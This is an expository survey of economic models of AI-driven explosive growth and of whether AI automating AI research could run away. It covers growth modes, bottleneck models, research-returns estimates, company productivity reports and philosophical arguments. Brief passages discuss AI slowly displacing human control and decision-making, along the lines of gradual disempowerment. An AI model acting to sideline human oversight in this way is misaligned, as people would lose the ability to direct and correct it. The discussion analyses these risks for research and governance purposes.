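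People may also misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks and randomly chose when they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with it, though they had expected to be faster and afterwards still believed they had been. Those tools are now long out of date. In February 2026 METR wrote that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but that the effect was hard to measure because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI.

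A clear example of Rosa's circle comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026), who spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They watched people at work and interviewed more than 40. The company did not require anyone to use AI, but those who did worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. Product managers and designers began to write code, which engineers then had to review. Faster work raised people's expectations of one another, which made them rely on AI more.

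One company without a comparison group is much weaker evidence than an experiment with 7,137 people, and employees of a technology firm may be unusually keen, but the two findings are compatible. The workers who had the assistant in Dillon's experiment mostly had colleagues without it, so nobody could yet expect more of everyone. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, the whole workplace could adjust to the new speed, which is when the saved time disappears according to Rosa's theory.

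## What economic models say about explosive growth

Rosa and his colleagues think a modern economy must keep growing by a few per cent a year or collapse. Several economists have worked out what it would take for one to grow about ten times as fast. They usually call growth explosive when output rises by at least 30 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the economy in just over two and a half years.

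### Hunting, farming, industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combined estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he relied on population estimates and the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. He fitted the data with a sequence of ordinary exponentials, which he called growth modes, each with its own doubling time, whereas von Foerster had fitted a single curve with an ever-rising growth rate.

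| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The sequence fits the record better than a single curve that rises to infinity. It misses the estimates by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best such curve misses them by 10 per cent and reaches infinity in 2004.

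If the next mode brought a speed-up like one of these, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, it would be more than six million times larger after a year. In one case Hanson sketched, the change would first become noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by that measure the next mode is overdue. If industry lasts as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode would come in 2072.

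The narrow range of weeks comes from just three ratios. Hanson also tried a simpler fit, in which industry doubles output every 15 years. It matches the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He preferred the first fit, which implies that growth should by now be speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time, and that has not happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* puts the world economy's historical average growth at 3.5 per cent a year, which means a doubling every twenty years.

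Hanson repeated the forecast in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He predicted that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so the shorter range seems to be based on the 6.3-year figure. He has also conceded, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on early eras are "pretty poor". One growth modeller, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much to verbal debate when the data are this bad.

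The pattern is some evidence against assuming that economic growth must stay at 2 or 3 per cent a year. But two past transitions cannot show whether a third will come, so Hanson looked for a possible cause. He wanted something that would relieve the one shortage found in every part of the economy, human time and attention, and settled on machines that can do most mental work as well as people.

### Why machines that do everything could remove the limit

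An economy with a fixed number of workers gains less and less from each extra machine, because workers have to use the machines. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going. By the rule of thumb from the discussion of Kurzweil, if capital earns 40 per cent of income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 32 per cent.

Now suppose machines can do every task, including building more machines. Output Y is then simply proportional to the stock of machines K:

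Y = BK

Here B is what a pound's worth of machines produces in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = sB − d

Under full automation, capital no longer has diminishing returns. If a fifth of output is reinvested and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, today's ratio of output to capital, about 0.4, gives growth of only 3 per cent a year. If machine workers became so cheap that the ratio rose to 2, the same reinvestment rate would give 35 per cent, and output would double every two years and four months. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce.

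With B fixed, growth is fast but exponential, so there is no singularity. If B rises because machines also do research, the growth rate rises too. If output feeds research strongly enough, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. This is Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas, with machines in place of people.

In his 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy explained that rich economies settled into steady growth because capital and technology by themselves did not bring increasing returns. The number of researchers grew, but ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly balanced. Sufficiently rapid automation could upset that balance. After weighing the objections, including that no economy has ever grown by 30 per cent a year for long, he concluded that explosive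 growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments again and added two more ways growth could speed up. An AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one, since nobody has to raise and educate it. A burst of automation can also raise output sharply, even if it doesn't cover every task. They examined nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its makers want, and found none decisive. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by the same two researchers, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. However, several moderate obstacles together could still prevent explosive growth, even if no single one is decisive.

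### When a few tasks set the pace

Most of the dispute is about what happens if machines can do almost everything. Suppose a product needs ten tasks, each of which takes a worker one hour, so a worker finishes one product in ten hours. If machines do nine of the tasks instantly and for free, the tenth still takes an hour, so the worker finishes ten products in ten hours. Output has risen tenfold, but making the machines better at those nine tasks would raise it no further.

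The example assumes fixed proportions, in which no amount of one task makes up for a lack of another. Real production is more flexible. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as tasks become easier to substitute for one another. If all tasks start out equal and people do all of them, making 90 per cent of them free and unlimited multiplies output by 10^(1/(1−σ)), provided the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they find no other work, the multiplier is ten times smaller.

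| σ | Output if displaced workers move | Output if they stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 times | no gain |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | about 320 times | about 32 times |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited |

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to automation over time. It draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that work whose productivity hardly improves takes up a growing share of spending. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour, while almost everything else has become cheaper to make. So when machines take over a task, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. This lowers capital's share of income, while automating new tasks raises it. The two effects can balance, so that growth stays steady and capital's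 share stays well below 100 percent even when automation is nearly complete. Research tasks that are hard to speed up can likewise prevent an explosion of ideas.

For *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) had a chatbot list each industry's essential tasks over the past century and estimate when machines took over each one. They rightly call the measurement heroic. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, and that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would have been lost.

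Jones and Tonetti then made two forecasts, with σ at 0.3. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than on the old trend. If all machines start improving as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The second forecast holds only if no essential task requires people. If one does, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be half a per cent a year.

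The slow forecast is sensitive to two estimates, the strength of economic feedback and the rate of past automation. Its long-run growth rate is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back on itself through ideas and automation. With Φ estimated at 0.95 and n set at 1 per cent, the economy would drift over centuries towards growth of 19 per cent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 per cent, and at 1 or above growth explodes, so a small error in Φ can change the forecast drastically. If tasks were automated at half the rate the chatbot reported, the lower bound for the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

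The calculation other economists are most likely to quote covers a single step. If AI became infinitely productive at half of everything workers are now paid to do, about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 19 per cent. But the calculation holds the output of every other task constant, as in the right-hand column of the table, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers would do next.

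Researchers at Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, start from a σ of about 0.6, which raises the 19 per cent to more than 80 on the same one-step formula. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, they report that growth above 30 per cent a year requires machines to take over 50 to 70 per cent of tasks in their simulation, and that much tighter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a great acceleration. They also call the simulated results far too aggressive to be plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful thought experiments but "limited methodologically".

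The effect of automation on growth depends on how quickly tasks are automated. By the fixed-proportions rule, cutting the human share of tasks from 67 to 19 per cent, as Jones and Tonetti think American business did between 1950 and 2023, multiplies output about 3.5 times. That is growth of 1.7 per cent a year over 73 years, but it would have been 13 per cent a year over ten. Bottlenecks limit output, but if the limit is high, an economy can still grow explosively for a while as it approaches it. This is the best argument for Erdil and Besiroglu's side, and the weak-link models do not refute it, since they imply only that such a burst would end.

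The main disagreement is about how fast firms will hand tasks over to AI, which the theory doesn't predict. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to bottlenecks, but economists who accept that bottlenecks matter still differ widely. Jones and Tonetti report Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that it will add 0.7.

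### A bet on 15 per cent

Forecasts from people who build AI are much higher. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect some of them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at his company, has spoken of economies doubling in the 2030s. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline and would already be a massive change.

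They advise asking how rich people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Put this way, double-digit growth sounds less like a modest improvement on the present. The advice is good, though it shows only that such growth would be extraordinary.

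Moll and Imas list five conditions that they think must all hold:

- Firms across the whole economy automate quickly.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever machines make, and do not shift their money to things that need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself explodes.

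The second condition is Baumol's point again, and probably the hardest to meet. The fifth is not strictly necessary for a temporary boom. In the equation g = sB − d, growth of 35 per cent requires cheap machine workers but no further inventions. Moll and Imas grant that a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers produces a short growth explosion once capital replaces labour.

Moll has bet on his view in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll's side wins unless American output per head, after inflation, grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only above the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not qualify. At these odds of four to one, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks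 the chance of such a year is above 20 per cent. The odds are a poor measure of what the bettors believe, however, because $240,000 would matter less to the winners in a world that was suddenly so rich.

*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which the fastest scenarios for AI would bring growth not seen since the Second World War, along with a fall in the share of people working. The American economy grew that fast in the early 1940s, when war orders put idle workers and factories back to use, but an AI boom would have to do it without idle factories.

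### What it would do to people

In all these models, people remain as owners and consumers, so the models can't be used to predict whether humans would go extinct. They are more useful for judging whether anyone would still need human work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, examines this question in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assuming that computers can perform all economically valuable work.

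Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from accessory work, which it could grow without. In the model, computing power is limited at first, so people keep many jobs. As it expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some accessory work because computing power has more valuable uses. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power does, and growth would barely change if everybody stopped working.

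Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, because no employer will pay more than that, so they do not necessarily collapse. If it takes $40,000 of computing to replace a lawyer for a year, a lawyer earns about $40,000 a year. But labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose workers earn 60 out of an output of 100. If output rises to 10,000 while their pay doubles to 120, their share falls from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

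Hanson had reached a harsher conclusion in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He pictured the tasks people do as land and the machines as a rising sea. So far the water has mostly raised the value of the remaining dry land, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more useful. If the sea covers everything, wages fall too low for most people to live on. The wealth of people who own property and machine businesses would meanwhile grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it could keep everyone in comfort. That would require everyone to have a claim on the wealth through ownership, taxes or charity, and people with no property and nothing to sell would depend on what others chose to give them.

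Imas thinks some work will stay scarce because buyers want a person to do it. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. Care, teaching and live performance are likely examples. If people spend a growing share of their income on such things as they get richer, labour's share of income need not vanish, and Restrepo's result would fail. But the same spending would hold growth down, because the number of people is fixed. So the tasks that slow the economy also keep people in paid work, and explosive growth can last only if the economy has largely stopped needing workers.

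That comes closer to loss of control than to mere acceleration, and it happens in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Hanson expected something similar in government. He wrote that an economy that doubles within weeks favours fast machine minds in positions of authority and pushes slow human committees and regulators to the margins. He did not expect robots to exterminate anybody, because they would be part of the economy, just as short people do not plot to murder tall ones. The analogy is weak, since short and tall people need much the same things and each group depends on the other's work.

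Weak links also affect the risks from AI. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain gets stronger only when almost every link improves, but breaking one link can do great damage. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before automation made anyone rich. The slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's first forecast therefore does not guarantee that everything else will change slowly.

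### What the figures can show so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in ordinary economic statistics. In his analysis, a singularity depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above 1. If it is, computing takes up an ever larger part of the economy and raises overall growth. Productivity growth, capital's share of national income, and the share of spending on information goods should then all be rising. Most of his tests came out against a singularity. The rise in capital's share and the growing weight of computers and software among capital goods pointed towards one, but at the pace he measured, the threshold was still many decades away, perhaps a century.

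His data largely predate chatbots, but more recent figures look much the same. Moll and Imas put current American growth at about 2 per cent a year. Output per hour grew by around 3 per cent a year in the decade after 1995, when firms were learning to use the internet. It grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 2005 to 2019 and has grown by about 2 per cent a year since. Any gain from AI is therefore still smaller than the gain from the internet, and economists cannot easily separate it from the business cycle.

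Labour's share has moved further. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, it fell from 67 per cent of income in 2000 to 58 per cent in 2023. Restrepo's analysis would lead one to expect a fall, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so today's kind of AI cannot explain a fall that had mostly happened by then. Economists also blame foreign competition, the market power of large firms and the way statisticians count software.

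Jones and Tonetti's fast forecast has growth already at 4.2 per cent in 2020. Actual growth was lower, so machines in general have not been improving as fast as computers. AI might still bring that rate of improvement later, and growth per head of around 6 per cent at the end of the decade would be a strong sign of it. One quarter of high growth before then would be weak evidence, partly because building data centres adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not the computers ever pay for themselves.

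On the slower path, waiting also does little to show which outcome is coming. Jones and Tonetti simulated this path with every task eventually automated, with 3 per cent of tasks never automated, and with an intermediate share automated. Growth eventually explodes in the first economy and slows to half a per cent a year in the second, but their growth rates are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

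## Whether AI that improves AI would run away

In the economic models, explosive growth depends on how fast machines improve. If AI systems did the research that improves AI, they would help set that speed. Good had this idea in 1965, and researchers have now tried to quantify it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this feedback loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

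They concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data that go into a model. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, but it has to wait years for factories to make a better chip. A more efficient model does the same work with less computing, so the company can run more copies of it on the chips it already owns. If those copies do the research, the larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

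An AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading AI companies now employ. OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about half a million to do a job that takes a researcher a working day. If expert-level models need no more computing power than today's, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way.

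### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, which they treat mainly as efficiency, the work a model gets out of a given amount of computing. E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and below 1, researchers partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, the same effort brings smaller percentage gains as A rises.

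Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β), which rises along with A if λ is greater than β. In other words, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, must be above 1. When total effort doubles, efficiency eventually doubles r times, and under full automation each doubling of efficiency is also a doubling of effort. With r above 1, one doubling therefore pays for more than one further doubling. With r below 1 it pays for less, and progress slows down.

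Chan and colleagues average estimates for three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency.

| Doubling | Length, in months | Months since the start | Pace of progress afterwards |
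|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 5.1 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11 times |
| 12th | 0.2 | 18.3 | 26 times |
| All of them | – | 19.0 | infinite |

In this equation, as in von Foerster's population curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. Progress is therefore ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the time remains, which is just over 17 months into the 19. Chan and colleagues round this to 1.5 years. By then the software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The 19 months begin when AI takes over all AI research, so the calculation gives no calendar date. Chan and colleagues do not expect growth to become infinite, and they take the infinity as a sign that the equation breaks down earlier.

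The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be 1 or below because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β must be 0.72, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months instead of 17.

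Ord also uses r, but for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two versions have the same threshold, because both equal 1 when λ equals β. With Chan's numbers they are also almost equal, at 1.386 and 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

### How long one round takes

An equation like Chan's treats research as a continuous flow, as though every small improvement went to work the moment someone found it. In practice a company designs a model, trains it and only then sets it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and his main result concerns what has to happen to it. Ability reaches infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions both hold:

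- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

If only finitely many rounds of AI improving AI fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount to AI's ability, the total gain by that date is finite, however large each gain is. If infinitely many rounds fit and their total gain has no limit, AI's ability passes every level before that date.

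Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. Suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits. It still never becomes infinite, because the rounds take infinitely long in total. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to ability, then ability becomes infinite after about a century.

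Solomonoff's model, in which the doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, meets both conditions, and speed reaches infinity at year 4. If no doubling could take less than a month, there would be no singularity, but growth would still be extremely fast. The first five doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, and every later one would take a month. The machines would be 64 times as fast at year 4 as at the start, and about 260,000 times as fast at year 5.

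Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find a similar result in Chan's own equation. If improvements reach the automated workforce only after a fixed delay, however short, the blow-up disappears whatever the value of r. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months in the long run. This is much faster than exponential growth, because each round brings more doublings than the last.

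Ord thinks a floor is very likely. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model takes seconds, training a new model takes months, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades. The quickest of these loops soon run out of improvements if the slower ones stand still. He therefore sketches an explosion that comes in phases:

- AI improves exponentially, at the speed of human research.
- As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth is super-exponential.
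- The generation time reaches its floor, and growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential.
- Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

AI's self-improvement might level off because of limits on intelligence itself, but also because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a shortage of training data, or some weakness in the AI that started the process. Any of these other limits could stop it well below the perfect reasoner that some writers imagine. AI could also be dangerous without runaway growth. Ord notes that if automation made research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress.

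His result also implies that measuring r over one period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because whether one happens depends on the whole future course of the process. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

### How firm the estimates are

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three branches of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges they considered 90 per cent likely to contain the true value were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so the data suggest acceleration but do not establish it.

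Li and colleagues turned the first range into an illustrative probability distribution and got a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the blow-up is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. They warn that these are not forecasts. The long waits come from values of r only just above 1, where the acceleration would be hard to tell from steady growth for years.

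The estimates may be too high. Companies bought far more computing power during the years in question, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from larger computers. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not have that extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field, which is a crude proxy. But the estimates may also be too low. Most leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run. They also treat better models as equivalent to more researchers, though one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

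Even a high r would not produce an explosion if something else ran short. The most obvious shortage would be computing power, because millions of automated researchers would have to share the chips on which thousands of people now run their experiments. On the limited data available, an explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. More efficient algorithms do not solve this, since they reduce the computing needed for the large models and for the experiments in the same proportion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow like this. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, but some ideas help mainly in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing and fairly small ones with little.

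A shortage of data is less of an obstacle to AI research than to most other work. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028. Companies have partly made up for this by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, so that the models learn from the results. This works well in mathematics and programming. An AI researcher can likewise change a training program, run it and see at once whether it is faster, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

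Time may be a harder limit to get around. A large training run can take three months or more, which is the kind of minimum that Ord's argument requires. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but it's unclear how far that can go. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports simulations in which an agent that always picked the best available experiment needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times longer. Better judgement saves the time that researchers waste on bad experiments, but it can't make good experiments run faster.

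Some research tasks might also be impossible to automate, though nobody has measured which ones. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion could still happen in theory if the automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough.

### How much of the research AI already does

The companies that build AI supply most of the evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that lines of code overstate the gain. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that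 AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

Making researchers more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because they also wait for computers. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the fourfold figure, but gives a guess that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double the pace. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

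OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, where an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 adds up the running time of agents working in parallel, including those started by other agents. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* acknowledges that people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

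AI does best when a computer can score the answer. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Its model made the program three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 meant perfect training. Two people reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

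It is harder to score how well a model chooses what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. Picking moments when people had chosen badly favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

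A harder test is to give an agent a whole research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The agents could not look up the answers. They did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the results and clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

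The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed sensible ideas but dropped them after testing them on tiny datasets, and they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised the design of a study, they added caveats instead of redesigning it. They left more than half of the model budget unspent. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a small sample. But repeating one of the tests with a second company's model produced nearly all the same failures.

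Newer models have also fallen short on everyday work. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks of its own, according to a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

Anthropic responds to such results by arguing that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models now do well. If people only had to choose the direction, each could steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that research would speed up, but it doesn't show that research would run away. As long as people have to choose the direction, research effort grows more slowly than A, and Chan's equation does not apply. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet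 reached the threshold, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

Faster progress in AI does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models wrote only a few per cent of its code until early 2025, so AI doing research can hardly have caused the change. METR (2026) adds that companies tend to report successes, and that measures of AI ability lag because they register a gain only once a finished model shows it.

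#### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Yet 16 gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Many expected AI to be worse at coming up with ideas, or telling good ones from bad, than at running experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same a year later.

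People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that firms that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept, so the proportions are weak evidence of opinion across the profession.

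More evidence may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and others expected an early plateau. The two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new figures in opposite ways. Some insiders still make dated forecasts. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

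### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning behind a loop in which AI improves AI in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a machine of human-level intelligence AI, one more intelligent than any human AI+, and one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion does not require a sudden explosion.

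The step to AI++ works by repetition. If people can build a machine 10 per cent better than themselves at designing machines, then that machine should be able to build one 10 per cent better again, and so on. The argument relies on a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines would improve for ever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than their first designers. Chalmers considers diminishing returns a possible obstacle but an unlikely one, pointing out that the small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made a very large difference to what they could design.

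Ord's theorem shows that this argument lacks the timescale a forecast would need. Repeated gains of 10 per cent eventually pass any level, which satisfies the condition about unlimited gains, but they don't determine when that happens. Becoming 100 times better takes 49 such rounds, which is about twelve years if a round takes three months and less than one year if it takes a week.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that the comparison with Turing can't supply it, since a large return on one step does not show that returns stay high over dozens of steps. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck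 can hold back overall progress, chips and energy are physically limited, and exponential increases in computing have often produced only steady gains in performance.

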